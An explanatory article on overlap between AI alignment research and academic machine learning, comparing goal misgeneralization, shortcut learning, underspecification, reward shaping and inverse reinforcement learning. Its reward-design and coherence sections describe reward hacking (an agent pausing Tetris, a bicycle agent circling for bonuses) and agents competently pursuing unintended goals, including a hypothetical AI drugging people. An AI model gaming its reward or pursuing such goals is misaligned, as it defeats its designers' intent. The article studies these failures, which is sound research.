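# Rediscovery and duplicated effort between AI alignment research and academic machine learning

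## Who the communities are and what counts as rediscovery

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. The people who work on it form a recognisable community with its own forums, fellowships and funders. Academic machine learning, the study of programs that learn from data, has its own specialists in many of the same problems, including how a trained system behaves in unfamiliar conditions, how to state a goal that a machine cannot game, and what goes on inside a neural network. Researchers in the two communities have repeatedly arrived at the same ideas under different names, often without citing each other.

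Rediscovery means reaching a result or method that someone had already published, without drawing on the earlier work. It differs from renaming, which gives a new term to a concept that already has one, and from reframing, which restates a known idea in a form that suggests new questions or methods.

### The alignment community

Much alignment research first appears on websites. One of these is LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI. According to the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, LessWrong relaunched in late 2017 with new software and a full-time team. The same team then built the AI Alignment Forum for technical work. Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, described it as a hub for research and said a core goal was to make entry easier for newcomers.

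Anyone can read the Alignment Forum, but few people can post on it without review. In *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, a 2021 Q&A, the administrators put the number who could at 50 to 100. Everyone else could post on LessWrong, where a member might promote the piece to the Forum, or submit it for review. The administrators preferred a forum to a journal because it published work immediately and let readers rate quality, which they regarded as a form of peer review. But an academic who searches only conference proceedings may never find this work.

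Companies also publish on their own sites. Mechanistic interpretability (MI), the attempt to explain a network through its internal computations, grew out of Circuits, a series of online articles that OpenAI researchers wrote between March 2020 and April 2021. Some of them moved to Anthropic and continued the series there. In their history *Mechanistic?*, the academic interpretability researchers Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) report that until mid-2023 most MI work circulated on blogs, forums and chat servers and at invitation-only workshops. The word "mechanistic" has since gained several meanings, including a purely social one that refers to work by people from this community.

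Newcomers often enter alignment research through fellowships. The best known, MATS, pairs fellows with mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and smaller research groups, and provides a stipend, housing and $24,000 worth of computing. By its own figures, MATS has supported over 500 researchers since late 2021, and three quarters of those who finished before 2026 now work in alignment, transparency or security.

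These people work on a wide range of topics. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* draws on a year of alignment papers from the preprint server arXiv and all the Alignment Forum's posts. It lists 44 outputs on sparse coding (breaking a network's internal signals into simpler parts), 11 on safety in reinforcement learning and three on defences against poisoned training data. Academics have also worked on all three topics.

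### The academic subfields

An academic subfield is a research area organised around peer-reviewed venues. The one that overlaps most with alignment research is interpretability within natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. NLP interpretability researchers study how language models work, and Saphra and Wiegreffe date the subfield's first focused analyses of neural models to 2016. Its main venues are the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which added a main-conference track for interpretability in 2020, and the BlackboxNLP workshop. The workshop has run every year since 2018, with its ninth edition scheduled for October 2026 in Budapest (BlackboxNLP, 2026). Under its *Call for Papers* (2026), full papers go through double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's names, and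 accepted ones enter the ACL's permanent archive. The organisers now list mechanistic interpretability among their topics.

Robustness researchers ask whether a system keeps working when its inputs change or an adversary tampers with them. Reinforcement learning researchers study systems that learn by trial and error. Both groups publish mainly at the large general conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Some of their work is called safety but draws little on the forums. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) mapped which terms occur together in the titles and abstracts of peer-reviewed safety papers. One cluster centred on safe reinforcement learning, another on supervised learning (learning from labelled examples), and the largest on trust, accountability and assurance. The paper interprets this body of work as an extension of ordinary engineering safety.

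The two sides also tend to count different things as success. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes mainstream researchers as showing what a system can do and reporting its average score on a shared benchmark. Alignment researchers have to show that a system will not do certain things even under pressure, so they care more about the 0.1% of cases that failed than the 99.9% that passed. This contrast oversimplifies robustness research, where academics were studying deliberately hostile inputs by 2015. Navaie draws on that work.

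The communities' memberships also have no clear boundary. Saphra and Wiegreffe classify a paper as mechanistic interpretability (MI) if its lead authors entered the field through the MI or alignment community, and as NLP interpretability if they have close ties to the ACL community. Sorting by venue would give different answers. The reference list of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) includes a paper on goal misgeneralization from ICML 2022 and one on misspecified rewards from ICLR 2022, which address central alignment topics but appeared at mainstream conferences. Sorting by people seems better for studying who read whom, though it is awkward for researchers who belong to both communities.

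There are more and more such people. In April 2026 the founders of the Alignment Journal complained that alignment research was scattered across journals unfamiliar with the field, conferences that overvalue short-term performance gains, and forums where expert review is uneven. The senior editors the journal announced in September include Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who runs an alignment group at MIT, Benjamin Van Roy, a Stanford professor of reinforcement learning, and Vanessa Kosoy, whose work developed largely outside universities.

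### What a model learns, and how researchers look inside

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training means showing the model examples and adjusting those numbers until its outputs are close to the desired ones. A model could do well by memorising the examples, so engineers keep back some examples from the same source and score the model on them after training. This is called a held-out test.

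A toy case in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) shows why that last condition matters. A network sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. At least three rules would pass the held-out test: going by the object's shape, counting the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or going by the object's location, which happened to match its category in this dataset. People use shape, but a standard neural network learned to use location. More tests on the same kind of pictures could not have exposed the mistake, because all three rules give the same answers on them. Testing on pictures with the objects in new places would expose it.

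Moving the objects creates a distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it later encounters. Robustness researchers have studied such shifts at length, and alignment researchers worry about them for their own reasons. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) discusses the connection.

In reinforcement learning, the model, usually called an agent, learns from a reward instead of labelled examples. The reward is a number that scores what the agent did, and training pushes it towards behaviour that earns more. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the standard cautionary example, a video game in which the agent earns reward only for collecting a coin. Although nothing was wrong with the reward, the agent learned to go to the end of the level, where the coin sat during training. Once the coin moved, going to the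 end was no longer the same as collecting it.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) formalizes the shift in this example as a change in the share of "distinguishing" levels, where the true goal (get the coin) and the proxy (get to the end) diverge by at least some fixed amount. This share is α in training and rises to β once the agent is in use. The worrying case is α near zero and β near one, because the agent then almost never meets a level that would correct it until people are relying on it.

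The work described so far concerns behaviour, but interpretability researchers study what happens inside a network. For any input, each unit in the network computes a number called its activation, and a probe is a small second model that predicts some property of the input from those numbers. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes how to probe for parts of speech. Researchers collect sentences with every word's part of speech labelled, run the sentences through a language model and record the activations at one layer. They then train a classifier to predict the part of speech from the activations alone, and test it on held-out examples. High accuracy suggests that the activations contain this information.

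Whether the model uses the information is another matter, as Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, stresses in a review of the method. The probe may have memorised its training words. Hewitt and Liang, whose work Belinkov reviews, checked for this with a control task, the same words with random labels:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Simple linear probes tended to have high selectivity and more complex ones low selectivity, so a complex probe's high accuracy may reflect the probe more than the model. Even a selective probe can detect a property that the model doesn't use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy built datasets in which every example had the same value of a property, so that the property could not help the model with its task. Probes could still learn to predict it. To learn whether a model uses a property, researchers have to intervene.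 In activation patching, for instance, they replace an activation with its value from another input and check whether the output changes.

### Four kinds of overlap

Saphra and Wiegreffe quote NLP researchers who complained in public that work from the MI community was "not new", or that its authors tended to "reinvent" older tools. A complaint like that can mean any of four things:

- The two sides have the same result. Neel Nanda's 2022 guide to MI credited activation patching to a paper from that year, although, as Saphra and Wiegreffe point out, two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020.
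- They have the same phenomenon under different definitions. The network that went by location and the agent that ran past the coin both learned a rule that matched the intended one only during training, yet academics call the one shortcut learning and alignment researchers call the other goal misgeneralization.
- One side has a method that would transfer. NLP researchers learned to check their probes by intervening on the model, and the same check suits the sparse autoencoder, a newer MI tool that rewrites activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary.
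- They merely share a question. Academics in computer vision explained a network's output by highlighting the pixels that influenced it, while the Circuits researchers explained it by tracing the computation through the network's weights.

Strictly, only a repeated result is rediscovery. Where the two fields' definitions differ, each may cover cases that the other leaves out, so someone has to compare them line by line before calling either redundant. A method that could transfer from one field to the other is a missed opportunity, but an uncertain one, since it may not work in its new setting. Sharing a question is normal in science, and calling it duplication would make the term cover nearly everything.

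### Three tests, and the evidence for them

Three questions are worth asking about every alleged rediscovery: whether the two works make the same claim, whether the later authors knew of the earlier work, and whether the overlap did any harm. Each question needs different evidence.

Names are a poor guide to whether two ideas are the same, since one idea can have several names and different ideas can share one. A formal comparison of two definitions or algorithms can establish whether one implies the other and where they differ. An experiment can establish whether two methods behave alike in practice, or whether an old baseline does as well as a new technique, but only for the models and tasks tested.

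What researchers knew of earlier work is harder to establish. The publication record can show who published first and whether the later paper cites the earlier one, but not what anyone had read. For example, the credit for activation patching in Nanda's guide shows where the guide's readers would have placed the technique's origin, but leaves open what the 2022 paper's authors knew. Researchers' accounts can sometimes fill that gap, since only the people involved can report what they had read and why they looked no further, but memory is unreliable and anyone in a dispute over priority has a stake in it.

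Citation and co-authorship data can show how much two groups draw on each other overall, but not whether a particular author missed a particular paper. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. This is a different divide from the one between alignment and academic machine learning, and the sample of conference papers leaves out the forums.

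The harm from duplication is the hardest of the three to judge. Researchers can lose months deriving what was already in print, or reach a false conclusion that a known control would have prevented. But independent repetition also helps researchers learn which results hold up, and alignment research seems to have little of it. Navaie checked ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim. This is weak evidence because it rests on ten papers and a single coder; the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check runs up to 27.8%. Where replication is scarce, an accidental duplicate may still have some value if somebody notices that the two results match.

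Studies of how scientists in general duplicate one another's work can establish how common repetition is and what usually follows from it. They cannot settle any individual case, but they make it harder to blame the forums for something that happens in every field. NLP researchers also worry about repetition in their own field. The call for the Big Picture Workshop's *The Big Picture 2026* quotes a 1994 remark that NLP research is "not so much going round in circles as ascending a spiral", and contrasts this hopeful view with recent citation analysis. Some repetition would probably continue even if every alignment researcher attended academic NLP conferences such as ACL.

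## How the definitions of goal misgeneralization, shortcut learning and underspecification compare

By the end of 2020, academics had at least two names for failures like that of the network that sorted stars from moons by position: shortcut learning and underspecification. In 2022, alignment researchers settled on another, goal misgeneralization, for failures like that of the agent that ran past the coin. A shortcut is a kind of decision rule, underspecification is a property of a training procedure, and goal misgeneralization is something a trained system does in a new setting. The terms are therefore not exact synonyms, but they could describe different aspects of the same failure.

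### Shortcuts and underspecified pipelines

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* defines a shortcut as a decision rule that solves the training data and passes a held-out test on similar data, but fails on data that differ systematically from the training set. The intended solution works in all three cases. What counts as the intended solution depends on who is judging, so a rule is a shortcut only relative to somebody's purpose.

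*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives a more formal definition. It divides the input features into those relevant to the task and those that are not. A correlation between an irrelevant feature and the answer is spurious, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. This definition no longer requires a failed test, so a model that tells waterbirds from landbirds by the background is taking a shortcut even if nobody ever shows it a landbird in front of water. According to the paper, researchers developed this subject independently under several names, including spurious correlations, confounders and Clever Hans behaviour (after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading people's faces). Evidently, academic machine learning had a problem with duplicate names even apart from alignment research.

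Underspecification is a property of a pipeline, the whole procedure that turns training data into a model. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) defines a pipeline as underspecified if it could return many different rules with nearly the same, near-optimal error on held-out data. This becomes a problem when those rules behave differently elsewhere, because the held-out test provides no basis for choosing among them.

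"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" includes an example that uses an epidemic model instead of a neural network. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of roughly β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average time a person stays infectious. Early case counts therefore determine this difference, but not β or D separately. Two models with the same difference fit the early data equally well, yet the peaks they predict can be orders of magnitude apart. Which model the fitting procedure produces depends on its starting values.

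D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, where the intended rule cannot get the best training score because an unwanted feature carries real information. In one skin cancer dataset, doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they thought were cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the picture did not show, so the best-scoring model had to use the ink. Training that model again would produce the same defect, whereas retraining an underspecified pipeline with a different random seed can produce a model that fails in a different way. Engineers can therefore retrain a model to tell the two problems apart.

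### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, start from a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions that an agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) produces. They compare two explanations of it. Either the system is an "agent" that pursues some reward function R, or it is a "device" that follows some fixed policy d without pursuing anything. Each explanation gets a total probability, averaged over all the candidates:

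p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

Here η_agt and η_dev are priors, giving the plausibility of each reward function and each policy, respectively, before any behaviour is observed. A popular choice is to make p_agt(τ | R) proportional to exp(R(τ)), so that trajectories with more reward under R are exponentially more likely. Under the paper's Definition 2.1, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) holds on average over the trajectories it produces there. We can then use Bayes' rule to infer which goal the policy seems to have, since the probability of R given τ is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R).

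The definition is exact but hard to use. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and that the sums soon become intractable in large environments. They computed the sums only for a small gridworld.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the term by how well a model does tasks, rather than by rewards and trajectories. A model is capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning would make it do the task well there. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The definition does not require the model to have an inner representation of a goal or a desire to pursue it.

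Shah's definition covers any learning system, which Langosco's does not, but it is narrower in one respect. Suppose a new level puts the coin behind an obstacle that the agent never learned to climb, and the agent runs smoothly to the far wall. This is goal misgeneralization under Langosco's definition, because the reward is low and the behaviour looks purposeful, but a failure of capability under Shah's. The drawback of Shah's extra condition is that it relies on the notion of "a little tuning", which Shah and colleagues call provisional.

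### Causal confusion

Another name, "causal misidentification", comes from imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy an expert's actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. This matches the recordings almost perfectly but fails on the road, where the light stays off until the network brakes. The same network drives well when the dashboard is masked. The paper uses the term for cases where a copied policy fails because it has mistaken the causes of the expert's actions. The telltale sign is that the network drives worse when it has more information.

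*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) disputed the diagnosis, arguing that the problem is not causal but comes from having only finite data. On that reading, causal confusion is closer to underspecification, where the available data also fail to separate the candidate rules.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) explicitly connects causal confusion to alignment. The paper studies models that learn a reward function from people's preferences, and uses "reward confusion" to mean causal confusion in learning that function. According to the paper, earlier work treated causal confusion as a cause of complete failure to learn purposeful behaviour, but causal confusion can also lead an agent to optimize for the wrong goal. On this account, causal confusion is one cause of goal misgeneralization.

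### Two features that always agree

Chen and colleagues describe their problem with two features, z1 and z2, where the reward depends only on z1 but the two are highly correlated in training. A simplified version shows how the definitions differ. Let each feature be +1 or −1, let the correct answer always equal z1, and let the two features agree in every training example. The model predicts

w1·z1 + w2·z2

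When both features equal z, the prediction is (w1 + w2)·z. The training data give only one equation for the two weights, w1 + w2 = 1, so any pair that satisfies it predicts perfectly in training and on any held-out test from the same source.

| Weights (w1, w2) | When the features agree | When they disagree | Shortcut? | Goal misgeneralization? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Correct | Follows z1: always correct | No | No |
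| (0, 1) | Correct | Follows z2: always wrong | Yes | Yes, on Shah's definition |
| (0.5, 0.5) | Correct | Outputs 0: no answer | Yes, since it fails the harder test | Doubtful |

Underspecification has no column because it applies to the pipeline, and therefore to every row. A pipeline can be underspecified even if it happens to return (1, 0) and nothing ever goes wrong. (0, 1) is an example of causal confusion if the answers are an expert's actions and z1 caused them.

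Langosco's definition does not apply to the classifier in the table, because a classifier produces no trajectories. To apply it, we can turn the model into an agent that walks to whichever object it values most, and offer it one object with the intended feature and another with the unwanted one. With weights (0, 1) it walks competently to the wrong object, and both definitions apply. With (0.5, 0.5) it values the objects equally and may go to either. An observer could call that indecision, or could say the agent's goal is to reach any object that has one of the features, which it achieves every time. Whether this is goal misgeneralization depends on which goals the observer is willing to consider. Shah and colleagues require the system to be near-optimal on a "non-trivial task", so the answer also depends heavily on what counts as non-trivial.

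None of the definitions predicts which weights training will choose. A model in Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, does. They treat an agent's goals as weights on features and allow some features to be more salient, meaning that the network learns to value them faster. If training starts from zero, runs to convergence and involves no spillover between features, their formula gives the intended feature this share of the total value:

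s1² / (s1² + s2²)

where s1 and s2 are the saliences. Equal saliences give (0.5, 0.5). If the unwanted feature is three times as salient as the intended one, it gets 90% of the value, and the agent will nearly always choose the wrong object.

### How the categories overlap

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) links the three terms causally. A model trains on a finite sample, and far more rules fit the sample than are right for the whole population, so the problem is underspecified. Networks tend to learn simple rules and therefore exploit shortcuts. Some of the learned rules are spurious, and inputs that trigger misgeneralization will persist even as models and datasets grow. This account fits the two-feature example well. The problem is underspecified because either feature fits the training data, the model learns the more salient one, and its behaviour in the new setting reveals which one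 it learned.

Some cases belong to several of these categories at once. One classifier appeared to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took the picture. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* presents it as a shortcut, while Shah and colleagues list the same study as goal misgeneralization and give the learned goal as "detect hospital".

Some shortcuts fall outside goal misgeneralization. The shortcut paper includes reward hacking, such as a program that paused Tetris to avoid losing. Langosco and colleagues exclude such cases because reward hacking scores highly on the training reward, whereas pursuing a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on it. Alignment researchers consider this distinction between a badly stated goal and a well-stated goal that the system failed to learn basic to their field.

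The relation between goal misgeneralization and underspecification is the least settled. Langosco and colleagues say that their coin and maze environments leave the mapping from states to reward underspecified, and Shah and colleagues attribute goal misgeneralization in general to underspecified feedback. But Shah and colleagues also list the study of marked skin lesions as an example of goal misgeneralization, and D'Amour and colleagues had used the same study to illustrate a failure that is not underspecification. The two accounts are compatible only if the intended rule, which looks at the lesion alone, scores nearly as well in training as the rule that uses the ink, and this would have to be measured.

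*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* associates under-specification with misspecified goals rather than misgeneralized ones, because the designer's statement of the goal is incomplete. Shah uses the term for cases where the goal is stated correctly but the training examples leave something out.

Shah and colleagues call goal misgeneralization a subproblem of robustness, whether one describes robustness problems as distribution shift, underspecification or spurious correlation. The term is therefore narrower than these older ones, and any argument for a separate name must depend on what distinguishes goal misgeneralization from other robustness problems.

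### What coherence adds

Shah and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from other failures by its coherent behaviour. The system keeps some of its competence and uses it to pursue the wrong goal, so it can do more harm than a system that breaks down. In one of their examples of goal misgeneralization, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following and accumulated penalties, where random behaviour would usually have scored about zero. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is not goal misgeneralization.

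In supervised learning, the mark does very little to distinguish goal misgeneralization from shortcut learning. The weights (0, 1) give a wrong answer every time the features disagree, while a coin toss would be right half the time. An ordinary classifier can therefore do worse than chance by consistently following the wrong feature, which can be explained without mentioning goals. Almost any shortcut can be redescribed as a goal. For example, Shah and colleagues say that a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them had the goal of detecting snow. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that capability and goal are hard to disentangle in supervised learning, and they point to the open question of whether adversarial examples (images altered slightly to fool a network) are bugs or features.

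The case for keeping "goal misgeneralization" as a separate term is stronger in reinforcement learning, where capability roughly corresponds to knowing how the environment works and the goal to the reward function. An agent also acts many times in a row, so it can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad states that an incompetent agent would never reach, whereas a classifier's mistake ends with a wrong label. This seems to be the best reason for keeping the term, but it concerns how bad failures could get, not how bad they usually are. The agent in the coin game only missed a coin, while a car that waits for its own brake light before braking could kill someone without pursuing any goal.

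Capability failures and goal failures are not always easy to tell apart in reinforcement learning either. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers agents that propose targets for themselves and then judge whether they can reach them. That judgement is a capability, since it depends on knowing what the agent can do. When the judgement is wrong, the agent pursues a bad target, which looks from outside like a wrong goal. Correcting the judgement reduces both kinds of failure.

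Observers may also read goals into behaviour that has a simpler explanation. The shortcut paper adapts a rule from animal psychology: never credit a model with a high-level ability if shortcut learning would explain the result. Langosco's definition partly addresses this problem because it compares explaining the behaviour by a goal with explaining it by a goal-free policy, or "device". But the result depends on the priors. If the device prior gives enough weight to the exact policy that the coin agent follows, the agent is classified as a device and its failure no longer counts as goal misgeneralization, even though its behaviour is the same.

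Brown and Young tested whether behaviour stays coherent. They trained agents to reach a particular object in a maze, then offered them pairs of objects in mazes unlike those they had trained on. Nothing in the training determined which object they should choose. A single score for each object still predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, so the agents' preferences were largely consistent with one another. The evidence comes from one type of network in small mazes, with a single training run for each agent.

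The emphasis on goals has also produced a formal result that the older terms had not. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes goal misgeneralization as close to shortcut learning but concerned with shortcut reward functions instead of shortcut policies. Comparing two reward functions lets the paper define "distinguishing" levels and prove that a policy that pursues only the wrong goal can still pass as good enough if these levels' share of training is no larger than the margin by which training may fall short of the optimum.

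To prevent goal misgeneralization, the paper proposes training on the levels where the agent's regret is greatest. Regret is the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return. If the reward is reliable on all the available levels, near-optimal training of this kind provably rules out goal misgeneralization on any mix of them. The method, regret-based environment design, already existed, and its developers had promoted it for more efficient training and better general competence. Reframing it as an alignment method was useful because it led to a new application, and this depended on people who knew the academic method.

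### The dispute over the name

Goal misgeneralization had several earlier names. In 2018 Paul Christiano distinguished benign failures to generalize, where the system becomes incompetent, from malign ones, where it competently pursues something unintended. Other researchers used "reward-result gap" and "inner alignment" for closely related ideas. An earlier version of Langosco's paper used "objective robustness failure", but the team switched to Shah's term, partly to avoid giving one phenomenon two names.

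Langosco and colleagues cite the 2020 papers on shortcut learning and underspecification and call existing research on generalization largely complementary to their own. They claim that no academic work had focused on goal misgeneralization, and they trace public discussion of it outside academia to at least 2016. That was before the two 2020 papers, though dataset bias, an older name for shortcut learning, was already established. If a rediscovery is work that doesn't draw on the earlier work, the 2022 paper isn't one. The forum discussions before it are harder to judge, since they may have started from other concerns.

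Some alignment researchers consider "misgeneralization" a misnomer because it covers two different failures. Suppose an AI seemed, in training, to be making people happy. It might have learned a distorted concept of happiness, one that is satisfied by drugging everyone, or it might never have pursued happiness at all, only a mixture of things that happened to go along with it. These researchers compare the second failure to humans using contraception, since evolution never gave humans a concept of genetic fitness to misgeneralize. The two failures also need different remedies. A smarter system will probably understand what people mean by happiness, but understanding it does not make the system care about it. Using one label for both problems makes it easier to dismiss them both as a lack of skill.

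A researcher who helped write the 2022 definition replied that the drugging case is usually not goal misgeneralization. If the training objective was to make people happy and the system still scores well on it, the objective was misspecified. The researcher granted that the definition has flaws, because an agent may care about things that do not exist in the training environment and that the reward function does not cover.

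Another critic objected that "misgeneralization" implies there is one naturally correct way to generalize, and suggested "malgeneralization" instead. The reply was that the word was meant in its ordinary sense, as when a programmer says her software did the wrong thing because it departed from the plan in her head. The critic granted that this usage was not entirely wrong but still found it unhelpful for clear communication. The shortcut paper had made a similar point about image classifiers that see guitars in abstract patterns, saying that these networks do generalize, but not in the direction people intended.

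Brown and Young mostly avoid the issue by studying "goal generalisation", the broader problem of predicting from an agent's training what it will pursue in new settings. They connect their results to shortcut learning, causal confusion and the older finding that easily learned features can stop a network from learning others. They found that once an agent valued one feature of its target, it learned to value a new one much less. Psychologists had already described this pattern in animals and called it blocking. An animal that already associates a light with food may fail to learn that a second signal predicts the food just as well. The 2020 shortcut paper had noted the same parallel in a footnote.

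## Results on reward design that alignment research repeated or extended

Alignment researchers use the term reward hacking for cases where an agent learns exactly what its reward encourages, but the reward describes the task poorly. This differs from goal misgeneralization, in which the agent learns the wrong goal from a correct reward. Reinforcement learning researchers had encountered reward hacking by 1998, and by 2000 they had a theorem showing how to prevent one form of it and a first analysis of how to infer a reward from behaviour. Most later alignment work on rewards cites these results and builds on them. It more often overlooked work in economics, decision analysis, or lesser-known parts of reinforcement learning.

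### Bonuses that change the task

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They used reward shaping, which means adding smaller rewards on the way to the main one. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it could keep collecting rewards by riding in circles. In a passage that Klassen (2016) quotes in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they report that the agent circled its starting point with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

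In a smaller example, an agent can move back and forth between two states, A and B, the goal is one step beyond B, and every step gives a reward of −1. The designer adds a bonus of 3 for entering B. Each round trip from A to B and back then takes two steps and earns one bonus, for a net reward of 1. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the agent can collect more reward by repeating this trip forever than by reaching a goal of any finite value.

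Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), usually a rough estimate of how promising the state is, and pays the agent for changes in potential. For a move from s to s′ by action a, the bonus is

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now. Let γ = 1, Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 3:

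| Move | Fixed bonus for entering B | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | +3 | 3 − 0 = +3 |
| B to A | 0 | 0 − 3 = −3 |
| One lap | +3 | 0 |
| 100 laps | +300 | 0 |

The agent gets the same reward in both columns for stepping towards the goal, but under the potential-based scheme it loses the bonus when it returns.

The same cancellation happens on any path. If we add up the discounted bonuses over T steps, every potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves

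γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

When γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as the path gets longer. The second depends only on where the agent started, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and the best policy remains the best. According to Klassen's slides, near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal. These results hold even if the potential is inaccurate, although a bad potential can slow learning.

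Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or rescaling may produce suboptimal policies unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced some well-known shaping "bugs" to bonuses that were not potential-based. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against reading the converse too strongly, since other forms of bonus can be safe under extra assumptions. When applying the theorem to tasks that end, designers usually give every final state a potential of zero, because the agent might end in the wrong state if the potentials differed.

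Academics did not immediately see how this result related to their own older methods. Four years later, Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a standard learner with potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as one that gets no bonuses but starts with the potentials as its initial estimates. For most common ways of choosing actions, the two learners behave identically, so in a small discrete environment a designer could skip the bonuses and just set the starting values. Both techniques were already in use in the field before this proof showed they were equivalent.

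### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Instead of writing a reward by hand, a designer can try to infer one from how people act, which is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised the set of all reward functions for which an observed policy is optimal. They found that the set is large and always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under that reward. They proposed choosing the reward that best separates the observed policy from the alternatives, which is a sensible heuristic but does not show that this reward is the true one. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit a 1998 paper by Russell with the basic observation that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward.

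*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) showed that some of this ambiguity is harmless and some can be removed. Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states differ only in their scale and zero point, and an agent behaves the same under both in every possible environment. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and recommend ignoring it. They use the term experimental unidentifiability for cases where two rewards lead to the same behaviour in the environment the researcher observed but would lead to different behaviour in another. For example, a mouse that takes the dark arm of a maze may want the cheese at the end or may just prefer the dark, and the researcher could find out which by moving the cheese to a bright arm. Amin and Singh proved that a researcher who can choose any environment needs only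 a small, logarithmic number of them to recover the reward as fully as possible.

Alignment researchers took up inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as a way to give machines human values. In "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell modeled the problem as a game between a human and a robot. Both are scored by the human's reward function, but only the human knows what it is. The robot therefore has reason to learn, and the human has reason to teach, perhaps by acting in a way that would be inefficient for someone working alone. The shared game was a new addition to IRL. Accidental rediscovery was unlikely because Russell had co-written both the paper that proved the shaping theorem and the 2000 paper on IRL.

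Academic researchers read this work in turn. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the cooperative game takes place in one environment, so the old ambiguity remains even though the human can help reduce the robot's uncertainty. They suggest combining the game with their method of learning from many tasks.

All of these methods assume that the person acts optimally or nearly so. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is what the person wants and p, the planner, is the process that turns wants into behaviour. An observer sees only the resulting policy π = p(R) and has to recover both p and R from it.

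Any reward fits the behaviour if we choose a matching planner, the process that turns a reward into actions. Suppose somebody always orders tea instead of coffee. She may like tea and choose rationally, hate tea and always choose what she hates, or have no preference and follow a fixed habit. More observations, even in new environments, cannot tell these explanations apart, because each can be extended to cover them. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that this much is unsurprising and call their proof trivial.

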